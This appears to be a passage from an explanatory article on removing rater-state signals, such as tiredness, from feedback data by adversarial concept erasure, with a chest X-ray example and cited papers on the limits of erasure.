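He and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays. They tried to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with that diagnosis. Standard removal made the diagnosis harder to predict, yet a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Removing the differences separately within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost performance but left the tube about as detectable as standard removal did.

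For rater state, the equivalent is to remove differences between tired and rested raters separately within code prompts and within chat prompts, so that the model could still treat the two kinds of prompt differently. The developer would need to know the prompt type and the rater's state for the data used to fit the method. Dividing prompts into code and chat may also be too coarse. If tired raters got the harder code prompts, removing the difference within code could also remove information about difficulty.

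The adversary's failure doesn't prove that the state is gone, either. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that other classifiers could still partly recover attributes such as gender after adversarial removal. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) also reports that methods based on gradient reversal don't fully remove the protected information. Akbari and colleagues propose a stronger method that removes information gradually, so they can measure how much useful information is lost during removal. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives mathematical conditions for perfect removal with the least possible loss of useful information. None of the three papers tested rater state.

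Adversarial removal may be more useful for correction models, whose training text can include typing errors or shortcuts that have little to do with the content. A developer could try to hide those traces while preserving the content. The developer should then train new classifiers to detect the rater's state, because the encoder was trained against only the original adversary. The edits would still need checking, since hiding the signs of a hurried edit doesn't supply corrections that the rater never made.
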